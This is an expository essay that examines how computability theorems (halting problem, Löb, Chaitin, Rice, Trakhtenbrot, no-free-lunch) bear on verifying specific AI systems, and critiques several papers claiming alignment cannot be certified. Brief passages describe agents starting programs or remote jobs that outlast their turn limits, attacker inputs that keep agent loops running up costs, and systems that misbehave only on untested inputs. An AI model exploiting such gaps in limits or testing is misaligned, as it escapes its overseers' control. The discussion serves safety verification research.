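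An automated search found a prompt with which Meta's Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct followed all 1,857 rules correctly. Lewandowski and colleagues fixed the random seeds and made the model always choose its most likely token, so it always responds to the same input in the same way. No algorithm can predict, for every starting string, whether this model with this one prompt will halt, but that holds only in an idealised system where the string can grow without limit.

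The same researchers showed that networks with random weights can also follow all the rules. They trained only a separate encoder and decoder, which translate between the rules' symbols and each network's. Being universal is therefore not evidence of intelligence. An untrained network in a loop can meet the main requirement of Assumption 2, which Alfonseca and colleagues present as part of what it means to be superintelligent. Their argument applies equally to a Python interpreter that has access to something dangerous.

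In an ordinary agent, the model doesn't need to simulate a Turing machine token by token, because it can write a program and pass it to a code interpreter. The system then has several parts with different limits:

| Part | Can it run any program? | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the model | No | A fixed number of operations |
| The model in a loop | Yes, with a suitable prompt and unlimited memory | Turns, tokens and spending |
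| The code interpreter | Yes, with unlimited memory | Time and memory for each call |
| Other computers the agent can reach | Yes, with unlimited memory | Set by their owners |

A limit on one part of a system doesn't limit the others. An agent with a maximum of ten turns could use its first turn to start a program that never stops. It could also start a job on another computer that continues after the agent has finished. To make the behaviour of the whole system decidable by simulation, the developer has to limit every part that the agent can use.

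*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often developers get this wrong. The popular frameworks for building agents all provide limits. LangChain, for example, has a maximum number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. But developers can switch these limits off or put them where they don't cover the loop. Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches an agent's code for loops that repeatedly make costly calls without an effective limit. It reported 74 problems in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

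One of the confirmed cases was in the bisheng project. Its code keeps calling the model as long as the model's replies request another tool call, and it adds each web-search request and result to the next prompt. The loop usually ends when the model stops requesting tool calls, but nothing forces the model to stop. An attacker could try to write an input that keeps the loop going and runs up costs. On a real service, the loop could not continue forever, because the growing prompt would eventually exceed the model's context window or the account's budget.

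The tool checks the code for a limit that covers each loop. This is simpler than determining whether the loop will end, which is undecidable in general. The 68 cases are a minimum, because Hou and colleagues measured how many reports were correct but not how many loops the tool missed. They also excluded agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

A developer could also ask a language model to predict whether a generated program will finish. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested this on programs from SV-COMP, a competition for verification software. The best models predicted the right answer almost as well as specialised tools, but were much worse at producing a valid proof of it. They also did worse on longer programs. Such predictions could help a developer choose a time limit, but they don't justify running the program without one.

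### Can one program be right in every situation?

A further objection accepts that we need to verify only the systems we build. It holds that the real difficulty is to prove that one system behaves well in every situation it could meet, when nobody can list those situations in advance. *Radical Intuitionistic Rundumschlag*, a post on LessWrong, expresses this with quantifiers. Let $G(s, a)$ mean that action $a$ is good in situation $s$. People may believe that every situation has some good action, but they want a single policy $\pi$ that always finds one:

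$$\forall s\,\exists a:\ G(s, a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \pi\,\forall s:\ G(s, \pi(s)).$$

The post is right that this is a much stronger demand if $\pi$ has to be a program. For example, suppose each situation consists of a program and an input, and the possible actions are to answer "halts" or "runs forever". Each situation has a correct answer, but no program gives the correct answer in every situation.

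The result changes if we allow a third action, "don't know", and count it as good. A program that always gives this answer is then good in every situation. A better program could answer "halts" whenever the program it is given halts within a million steps, and "don't know" otherwise. We can prove that it never gives a wrong answer, although it has infinitely many possible inputs, just as the proof about the even counter covered every integer. An unlimited range of situations therefore doesn't rule out a proof, but requiring the best response in all of them might. The post concludes that we shouldn't expect a general proof either that alignment is possible or that it is impossible, unless we make substantial assumptions.

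*Evaluation Domain Incompleteness*, another LessWrong post, goes further and claims that no algorithm can list the situations that a limited agent has to reason about. Even if this is true, we could prove a guarantee for a larger set that has a simple description. For example, no algorithm can list exactly the programs that run forever, but a proof about all programs covers them. Similarly, a proof that a system never outputs LAUNCH on any input covers every situation that reaches the system through its inputs, whether or not anyone can list those situations.

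This works for requirements about what the system outputs, but less easily for requirements about what happens afterwards. Suppose a model with a fixed window writes the text of a program, and a user runs it on another computer. Every question about the model's output is decidable, but the program might be HaltHarm with a particular T and I built in. Whether it does harm then depends on whether T halts. Limiting the model's own running time doesn't remove the universal program, which is now in the environment.

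To prove anything about such consequences, a developer needs a *specification*, an exact statement of the property to be proved and of the inputs and model of the environment it covers. For example, the specification could assume that users run generated code only in a sandbox with a time limit. The proof would then give no assurance about users who run the code in any other way. Including more of the world in the specification makes the guarantee more useful, but also makes it harder to prove and harder to check against reality. Computability theory can show that some specifications are impossible to meet, but not whether a specification describes the world accurately.

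## Which impossibility theorems hold for every single system?

Rice's theorem constrains a specific AI system if that system is the verifier. Every verifier fails on some program, so a language model that people use to check code does too. Several other impossibility theorems also show that for every system of some kind, there is something it can't do. These theorems apply to each specific system of that kind, so we need to know exactly what the system can't do and whether anyone needs it to.

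### Löb's theorem and self-approval

Suppose a reasoner accepts only what it can prove from a set of axioms T. Let $\Box A$ mean "there is a proof of A from T". The claim that such a proof would be trustworthy is then $\Box A \to A$, or "if there is a proof of A, then A is true". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \Box A \to A, \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

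Therefore, unless the reasoner can already prove A, it can't show that a proof of A would be trustworthy. For example, if T is consistent, the reasoner can't show that a proof of 0 = 1 would be trustworthy.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves $\Box A \to A$. Add "A is false" to T as an extra axiom.
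2. From the enlarged axioms we can prove that T has no proof of A, because such a proof would make A true.
3. If T has no proof of A, then adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged axioms therefore prove their own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged axioms are inconsistent. So "A is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves A.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff connected this to self-modifying AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent runs a program only after proving from T that the program never returns LAUNCH. It now wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent can tell from the successor's code that it will run a program $b$ only after finding a proof that $b$ is safe. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, the agent needs

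$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \to \text{Safe}(b),$$

and by Löb's theorem it can prove this only for programs that it can already prove safe. It would have to examine the successor's possible choices one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that finds things the agent would not have found. The same difficulty arises even if the successor is an exact copy. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, study how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

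For a prohibition like this one, the agent lacks only the assumption that T is consistent. If $b$ returned LAUNCH, the record of that run would give a proof in T that it did, contradicting the successor's proof that $b$ is safe. An agent that reasons from T plus Con(T) can therefore approve a successor that reasons from T. But that successor has weaker axioms, and it can't approve an equal of itself either. If an agent started with a hundred extra axioms, each asserting the consistency of T and the axioms before it, its line of successors would lose one per generation and have none left after a hundred.

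Researchers have tried to design agents that can trust their successors without losing logical strength each time. Trusting successors too easily leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button. It leaves this to its successor, having proved that the successor will either press the button or pass the job to another successor that will get it done. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a forum post, lists constructions that avoid both this paradox and Löb's obstacle, but reports that researchers don't regard them as the final answer.

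An agent can also avoid the obstacle by proving something about its successor's design. If the successor's outputs all pass through a filter that deletes the letter L, the agent can prove that the successor never returns LAUNCH, even if the successor's axioms are inconsistent. Contributors to the busy beaver project could prove their deciders sound because each decider uses a particular method, such as looking for loops. A decider that accepted any Coq proof that a machine runs forever would be more powerful, but if Coq's logic is consistent, nobody could prove in Coq that this decider is sound.

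The agent can also check each of the successor's proofs before the program runs. Once it has a proof that $b$ is safe, it can conclude that $b$ is safe without having to trust proofs in general. But the agent then has to approve every decision.

Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The obstacle therefore doesn't disappear just because real systems are finite. It does depend on agents requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch results in which such agents preserve their properties over time.

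Doubt about whether T is consistent doesn't build up over a long series of modifications, because every step relies on the same axioms. Errors in things like hardware or the specification could build up. If each modification independently had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, there would be a 63% chance of at least one error in a million modifications. Löb's theorem doesn't concern errors of this kind.

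### Chaitin's theorem and weight files

A program that prints a file of a million zeros can be much shorter than the file. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ in some fixed programming language. A string is *incompressible* if no program shorter than the string prints it.

The blog post *They exist but you cannot catch ’em* (2020) explains why there are incompressible strings of every length. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter programs, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. Similar counting shows that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

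Yet it is almost never possible to prove that a particular string is incompressible. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms T of the kind Gödel's theorem covers, there is a number $L$ such that T doesn't prove "$K(x) > L$" for any string $x$. As nLab, an online mathematics reference, points out, $L$ limits what we can prove about complexity, not complexity itself. Only finitely many strings have complexity $L$ or less, and T may even prove this, but it can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than $L$.

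The proof uses a program that does the following:

1. List the proofs from T one by one.
2. Stop at the first proof of a statement of the form "$K(x) > L$".
3. Print $x$.

The program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number $L$. The axioms and the checker take up a fixed number of bits, and $L$ adds only about $\log_2 L$ more, so if $L$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $L$ bits. If it stopped, it would print a string that T had proved no program shorter than $L$ bits could print. The record of the run would prove the opposite, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, the program searches forever.

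The 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC gives a rough idea of the size of $L$. It does a similar job of checking proofs, and its table takes up about 4,300 bits, so $L$ for ZFC is probably a few thousand bits in a suitable language. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits. Nobody can prove from ZFC that the weight file of any particular network of that size is incompressible. Probably nobody can even prove from ZFC that no ten-kilobyte program prints the file.

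Weight files can have short descriptions that are hard to notice. Suppose a network learned a board game by playing against itself, using pseudorandom numbers from a fixed seed. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the training code is a program that prints the weights. This program may be thousands of times shorter than the weight file, but ordinary compression software would never find it.

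Chaitin's theorem therefore prevents anyone from proving that a large weight file has no hidden regularity of this kind, or that a short description of it is the shortest possible. It doesn't prevent proofs about what the network does, because axioms can settle some facts about an object much more complex than they are. The lecture notes *Incompressibility and Incompleteness* give the example of a simple theory that can determine whether a very complex number is odd or even, which depends only on the last digit. Similarly, we can prove that a network whose last step computes $-\text{ReLU}(z)$ never gives a positive output, whether or not its weights are compressible.

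### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that no language model can avoid *hallucination*, the confident production of false statements. They treat a model as a program that always halts and turns each text into another text. They assume a function $f$ that gives the only correct answer to each input, and train the model on examples of $f$. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of training, its answer differs from $f$'s on at least one input.

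They prove that for every model there is a computable $f$ on which it hallucinates, and that $f$ can be chosen so that it does so on infinitely many inputs. The proof lists all the inputs, and chooses each "correct" answer to differ from the answers the model gives at the training stages reached so far. Here is an invented example:

| | 2 + 2 | 3 + 5 | Capital of France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 7 | 1 | Blue |
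| After learning the first answer | 5 | 9 | Rome |
| After learning the second answer | 5 | 2 | Paris |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 2 | Oslo |

The first correct answer only has to differ from 7, so we choose 5. The second has to differ from 1 and 9, and the third from Blue, Rome and Paris. The model learns every answer it is taught, but the next correct answer always differs from what it would output.

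Xu and colleagues note that $f$ can be different for each model. They also prove that a single $f$ can defeat every model on a list, such as all polynomial-time models, which they say include every existing language model. But no polynomial-time program computes this $f$, because that program would itself be on the list.

The theorem by Xu and colleagues implies nothing about a fixed task such as addition. The method taught in schools always halts, so it counts as a language model under their definition, and it never makes a mistake. Whether a particular trained network adds correctly depends on that network. Xu and colleagues accept that enlarging a model might eliminate its errors on polynomial-time tasks.

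"Hallucination is Inevitable" argues that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world because the formal world it defines is part of the real one. But its proof shows only that each model would give wrong answers under *some* possible definition of the correct answers. The same proof works for a pocket calculator if we define the correct answer as the calculator's answer plus one.

The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the conclusion, calling hallucination an innate limitation and external aids such as document retrieval indispensable. Xu and colleagues likewise argue that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to a database, since it learns about $f$ from more than examples. But a model with a fixed database and a code interpreter is still a program that turns texts into texts, so we could construct an $f$ that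 the combination gets wrong. If the theorem were a reason to distrust a model by itself, it would also be a reason to distrust the model with these tools.

The paper's list of difficult tasks is more informative, because those tasks don't depend on the model. One is to list every string of length $n$ that can be made from two letters. There are $2^n$ of them, so any model limited to polynomial time must fail when $n$ is large. Another is to decide statements in Presburger arithmetic, which covers addition and order but not multiplication, and provably takes even longer in the worst case. These limits apply to every named model with such a time limit, but also to any other program with the same limit. A model can also avoid a false answer by declining to give one. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is an error unless $f$ gives that answer, though Xu and colleagues say elsewhere that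 a model that never answers never hallucinates.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

In reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the number of inputs on which a model errs matters less than how often those inputs come up. An infinite set can have a very small probability. For example, suppose we pick a positive whole number, with probability 1/2 for 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3, and so on. The probability of picking a number above 20 is less than one in a million, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

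For any set of correct answers and any probability distribution over inputs, enough training data can make the probability of error as small as we like. The proof uses a learner that memorises its training examples and returns an empty text for any other input. Very long inputs are rare, so we can choose a length that nearly all inputs stay below. There are only finitely many inputs up to that length, and with enough examples the learner will have seen nearly all of those likely to come up.

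The amount of data required is enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible texts of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that no learner could manage with much less data unless we assume something about the task. They also assume that every training example is correct and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the examples. An attacker who searches for rare inputs that cause errors would break the second assumption.

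The result therefore shows that the diagonal argument doesn't explain the hallucinations we see, since that argument applies equally to models that almost never err. It doesn't show that developers can make hallucinations rare in practice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that any practical problem must come from the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires. According to Xu and colleagues, Kalai and Vempala come closer to explaining hallucinations by showing that training a model to predict text accurately can lead to them even when the training data contain no errors.

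### No-free-lunch theorems

The *no-free-lunch theorems* are about learners that generalise from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, we predict whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

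To see why, take any method and any pattern of successes and failures over three days, such as right, wrong, right. The method's first prediction was right, so we know the first day's outcome. From that outcome we can work out the method's second prediction, which was wrong, so we know the second day's outcome too, and likewise for the third. Each of the eight patterns therefore fits exactly one history. If all histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what happened the day before.

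That assumption is very strong. If every history were equally likely, then after a thousand tasty breakfasts in a row, the chance that the next one is tasty would still be 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that treating every history as equally likely amounts to assuming learning is impossible.

David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, replies that he uses the equal weighting as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that the world is like this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, its average score is

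$$\sum_f P(f) \times \text{score on } f.$$

The theorems are about this sum when every $P(f)$ is equal. They don't limit the score for any one $f$, so a learner can be perfect at a given task and still average no better than chance.

Wolpert thinks the theorems create a problem for anyone who claims one method is better than another without assuming anything about $P(f)$. Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the best. Keeping the worst would do just as well on new data, averaged equally over all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has given no reason to weight all problems equally, so he hasn't shown that the two methods are equivalent. They accept the weaker result that for every learner that uses only data, there is a task on which it does badly and another such learner does well.

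The proof in the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) uses averaging only as a step towards showing that every learner does badly on some particular set of labels. Suppose there are $2m$ possible inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of at most $m$ of them. If we choose every label by tossing a coin, the learner will on average be wrong about half of the inputs it hasn't seen. These are at least half of all the inputs, so its average error is at least a quarter. Some particular choice of labels must therefore give this learner an error of at least a quarter. That choice depends on the learner, since one that always guessed exactly those labels would make no mistakes.

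AI safety testers who see only a system's outputs therefore need some assumption to conclude anything about untested inputs. Suppose a model never returns LAUNCH on a million different prompts. Many other functions give the same answers on those prompts and return LAUNCH on the next one. If the prompts are a random sample of what users will send, testers can conclude more, because a failure rate of 3 in a million would have produced at least one failure with 95% probability. That conclusion still wouldn't cover an attacker's prompts. A developer who has the weights isn't limited to examples, since the weights determine the output for every input.

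### What is fixed first?

We can tell what an impossibility theorem implies about a specific AI system by checking whether the theorem fixes the system or the task first, and who chooses the other.

| Result | Fixed first | Chosen afterwards | Who might choose it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A verifier | A program | Someone trying to get code past the verifier |
| Hallucination theorem | A model and its training | The correct answers | Someone the model has to predict |
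| No-free-lunch theorem, without averaging | A learner | The correct labels | Someone the learner has to predict |
| Löb's theorem | A reasoner's axioms | Trust in all proofs from those axioms | A developer who wants the reasoner to approve its equals |
| Chaitin's theorem | A set of axioms | Any sufficiently long file | Anyone |
| Halting problem | The task | Any system | Anyone |

If a theorem proves that every system fails at the same task, then any specific system fails at it too. For example, no AI system will ever solve the halting problem for all programs and inputs, so the only remaining question is whether anyone needs it to. Suzuki and colleagues also prove a version of the hallucination theorem in which every possible model fails to match the same set of correct answers. But no program can compute a correct answer for every input in this case, so the result doesn't apply to computable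 tasks such as addition.

When a theorem fixes the system first and then picks a task that the system fails at, that task may be one that nobody would ever give it. The capital of France stays the same whatever a model answers, but some correct answers depend on people who may know the system. Suppose a model has to predict an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors, and the opponent has a copy of the model and all its inputs, including any random numbers. The opponent can run the copy and play a different move from the one it predicts, so the model will be wrong every time. The hallucination theorem uses the same construction, with $f$ in place of the opponent's moves.

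Spivack's self-published article, *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, reaches a wrong conclusion by ignoring this order. It describes a theorem that no sufficiently expressive system contains a procedure that always gives a correct verdict about a non-trivial behavioural property. A companion theorem extends this to procedures for judging every possible self-modification. Spivack infers that no version of a self-improving AI could ever guarantee that the next version is safe. But these theorems fix the procedure first and then find a case that it gets wrong, so they don't rule out a proof about one particular next version. For example, if the next version only adds the filter that deletes the letter L, the current version could prove that the next one never returns LAUNCH.

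Spivack also recommends external verification because the theorem limits only what a system can certify about itself. An external verifier can have stronger axioms, which helps with the limit from Löb's theorem. But if the verifier is an algorithm, Rice's theorem applies to it as well, so it will fail on some program.

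## Do recent proofs that alignment cannot be certified succeed?

Three recent papers combine theorems like these into a general argument that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned. Each paper contains at least one correct result, but its conclusions go further than its theorems justify.

### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal defines an AI system as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to outputs, where $\theta$ is its parameters, such as a network's weights. An alignment objective gives each system a score from 0 to 1, and a system counts as aligned if its score is high enough. A verifier takes a system and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". It is *tractable* if it runs in time polynomial in the size of $\theta$.

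Her main result is that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For ordinary networks, a verifier can have any two of these properties. An exhaustive solver is sound and complete but may take exponential time. A verifier that certifies only a limited range of inputs can be sound and tractable. One that calls every system aligned is complete and tractable.

The trilemma rests on two theorems. The first is that no sound and complete verifier is tractable. It relies on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems and on NP-hardness for other systems, which Agarwal accepts include deployed language models. She states the theorem for every non-trivial property, which is too broad because some can be checked with a single run. For properties that are NP-hard to check, the theorem is correct if P ≠ NP, but it applies only to verifiers that must handle every network.

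The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. A tractable verifier has time to run a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all of them. The verifier must then give both systems the same verdict. Because a sound verifier can't certify the misaligned system, it must also reject the aligned one, so it is incomplete.

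This proof treats the verifier as having access only to the system's outputs. But the definition gives the verifier the system itself, and measures the verifier's running time against the size of $\theta$. A verifier that reads $\theta$ can distinguish two systems even if they produce the same outputs on every input it tries.

### A threshold that one test can check

Agarwal illustrates the trilemma with a simple system. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. Its score is $1 - \theta$, the share of inputs for which it outputs 1, and it counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. The system with $\theta = 0.04$ is aligned and the one with $\theta = 0.06$ is not. They differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests outside that range can't distinguish them.

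A verifier that reads $\theta$ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and tractable, so the example doesn't illustrate the trilemma.

Even a verifier that can't read $\theta$ needs only one test, on the input 0.05. If the output is 1, then $\theta < 0.05$ and the system is aligned. A verifier that certifies the system only in that case is sound, and it misses only one aligned system, the one with $\theta = 0.05$.

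Agarwal calculates that with $n$ tests, a range of aligned systems at least $\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$ wide must go uncertified. But in her proof she fixes the tests first and then chooses a standard of alignment that falls in a gap between them, whereas a developer knows the standard before choosing the tests.

If the second theorem held for verifiers that read the weights, it would prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Whether a ReLU network's output ever reaches a given value is a question in NP, even though the network has infinitely many possible inputs. If P = NP, a fast verifier could therefore answer it correctly for every network, but the theorem would rule out such a verifier.

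Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier that reads the weights. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to return at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. She applied *interval bound propagation*, which uses the weights to calculate a lower bound on the output over a range of inputs. It certified regions covering up to 49% of this target area. For the whole area, the lower bound was 0.0002, far below the required 0.5.

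Agarwal attributes this shortfall to the second theorem, but the method had already covered infinitely many inputs without trying them one at a time. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in part of the area. We could find out exactly where it holds, because each ReLU unit switches on or off along a line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so we would only have to check the corners.

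### What finitely many tests can't show

The second theorem does establish an important limit on testers that see only outputs. Suppose such a tester knows nothing about how a system works. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, some other possible system gives the same outputs on every test but returns LAUNCH on an untested input. A sound tester can't certify that other system, and it can't tell the two apart, so it can't certify any system as never returning LAUNCH, no matter how much computing power it has.

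This limit applies to every named system, but only if the tester has no evidence except outputs. The weights would provide more evidence, and partial knowledge of the design can too. In the threshold example, one test was enough because the tester knew that the system compared its input with a threshold. A limited context window makes the number of inputs finite, but there are still far too many to test.

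Agarwal uses this limit to interpret published safety claims. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. She accepts this as an accurate description of OpenAI's tests, but points out that it puts no bound on what GPT-4 does outside those tests. She recommends that developers state which inputs a safety claim covers, what error it allows and what it leaves out. This is good advice whether or not the trilemma holds.

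Repeated testing has the same weakness, as Gumbau Mezquita shows with a system that keeps updating itself. Testers try the inputs 0 to $t$ on version $t$, so the set of tests grows with every update. Version $t$ behaves well on those inputs and badly on all larger ones, so every version passes all its tests despite being unsafe. The construction works only because the tests are predictable. Testing one larger number or reading the code would expose the problem.

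### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita's central claim is that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive artificial general intelligence (AGI) infallibly, completely and tractably. When the verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's theorem that any suitable set of axioms leaves some truths unproved. Neither theorem shows that a particular system's safety can't be proved. When the verifier has to cover only finite computers, he relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

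Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about *first-order logic*, a language for statements about objects and their relations that uses words such as "every", "some", "and" and "not". A *structure* is a set of objects together with a list of which objects stand in which relations. For example, the objects could be computers and the relation "can send data to". The statement "every computer can send data to some other computer" is then true in some structures and false in others.

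The theorem is that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof turns the halting problem into a question about structures. For any Turing machine M that starts on a blank tape, we write a statement $H_M$ that describes a complete record of M halting. The objects act as numbers that label both the steps of the run and the cells of the tape. The relations specify the order of these numbers, the symbol in each cell at each step, and M's state and position. $H_M$ then makes three claims:

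1. At the first step, the tape is blank and M is in its starting state.
2. Each later step follows from the one before it according to M's table.
3. At some step, M halts.

$H_M$ is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so "not $H_M$" is true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever. An algorithm that could always recognise statements true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

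If a statement is false in some finite structure, we can discover this by checking larger and larger structures, but no computable rule determines when it is safe to stop. For example, one five-state machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. For this machine, the statement "not $H_M$" is true in every structure with fewer than about 47 million objects and first fails at about that size.

### What counts as a hardware configuration?

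Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration, which is why he thinks that making computers finite doesn't avoid the problem.

But the structures in Trakhtenbrot's theorem can have any finite number of objects, even more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If we limit that number, only finitely many different structures remain, and an algorithm can check them all. That could still take far too long, since there are $2^{100}$ ways to define a single relation between pairs of just ten objects.

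The theorem also covers every possible statement, and its proof uses a different statement for each Turing machine. A developer with one system and one specification has one statement to prove, and a short proof may cover every size of hardware. For example, the earlier program returns LAUNCH only if its even counter becomes odd. On a real computer with $k$-bit numbers, the counter goes back to 0 when it reaches $2^k$, but it stays even, so the program is safe for every $k$.

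Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any fixed finite structure, but warns that checking it may be infeasible. He gives chess as an example. An ordinary board has about $10^{44}$ possible positions, and he claims that finding an efficient way to evaluate them is equivalent to determining whether P = PSPACE. But the complexity result he cites is about boards that grow without limit. On an 8 × 8 board, a player can prove that a particular position is a forced mate in three moves without examining all $10^{44}$ positions.

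His remaining reason for demanding a guarantee over all hardware is that an AGI may rewrite itself into a configuration nobody has checked.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a computable rule $\Phi$ that turns any program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. He assumes that if two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions. $\Phi$ *preserves* a property P at $x$ if $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ both have P or both lack it.

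His theorem is that, for some rules $\Phi$, no algorithm can determine for every program $x$ whether $\Phi$ preserves P. It requires that $\Phi$ make at least one safe program unsafe, and that P fail both for a program that always loops forever and for that program's next version. The theorem is correct because whether $\Phi$ preserves P at $x$ depends only on the function that $x$ computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

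He then concludes that even if we know $x$ is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, because $\Phi$ also counts P as preserved when both versions are unsafe. In his example, P is "halts on every input", and the next version of any program runs forever on every input except possibly 0. No next version is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The hard part is finding out whether the current version is safe, which his conclusion assumes we already know.

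The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose P is "answers OK to message 0", and each version answers message $n$ as the previous version answered message $n + 1$. One version could answer OK to message 0 immediately, but run an arbitrary program T before answering OK to message 1. We know this version is safe, but the next one is safe only if T halts.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that we can certify a system permanently only if it eventually stops changing what it computes. He calls such systems narrow and concludes that no truly general system can have a lasting certificate. The following counterexample meets all his assumptions. Suppose a version of a system is safe if it answers every message with a number. If a version answers message 0 with an even number, the next version adds 2 to every answer. If it gives any other answer, the next version returns LAUNCH to every message.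 Suppose the first version answers every message with 2. Its successors answer with 4, 6, 8 and so on. The system never stops changing what it computes, but we can prove that every version will be safe because the answers stay even.

He also rejects supervision by other AI systems, arguing that a supervisor of a general AI must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. But a small proof checker, which isn't general, can end this regress as it ended the one about ever-larger computers.

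Gumbau Mezquita's results do show that no general method can predict which self-modifications are safe, so a developer who wants a guarantee must restrict the changes or check each new version before it runs. He concedes that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question that no universal theorem can answer. A proof about that system could also answer it.

### Do safe systems have measure zero?

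In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe systems are too rare to find. A *policy* is a function from inputs to outputs, and it is perfectly safe if none of its outputs is harmful. We can think of a network with $n$ weights as a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each weight. A set of points has *measure zero* if its volume is zero. For example, a line on a sheet of paper has no area, so a random point on the sheet has zero probability of lying on it.

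The set of safe ReLU networks can have positive measure, contrary to Yao's claim that it has measure zero. For example, if a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + b$ and only negative outputs are harmful, the network is safe for every $b \ge 0$, which is half of all possible values of $b$.

Yao claims in the proof that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. But Yao also states that a network's safety margin varies continuously with its weights. So a network that exceeds the required margin stays safe under any small enough change. The safe networks around it fill a small ball, which has positive volume.

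Yao's own simulation also contradicts the claim. If policies with a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1% had measure zero, the simulation should have found none. It found 186 among 50,000 random linear policies (0.372%), so a random search would find one after about 270 attempts on average.

A further theorem extends the claim from perfect safety to any positive error rate. The proof assumes that a looser limit on errors allows fewer policies, when it allows more. A limit of 100% allows every policy, so the theorem wrongly implies that the set of all policies has zero volume.

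### Rarity and selection

If safe networks did have measure zero, a network with randomly chosen weights would almost certainly be unsafe, but a network that someone designed or trained could still be safe. The whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people choose whole numbers all the time. Any single network also has measure zero, whether or not it is safe. The set of all networks that a computer can store has measure zero too, because fixed precision allows only finitely many combinations of weights.

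Yao also counts policies. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions from $m$ bits to one bit, and Yao assumes that only one of them is safe, for example the function that always returns 0. For $m = 10$, the safe fraction is about 1 in $10^{308}$. But anyone can write that function in one line of code. The same count applies to every task with exactly one right answer per input, including tasks that ordinary software performs perfectly.

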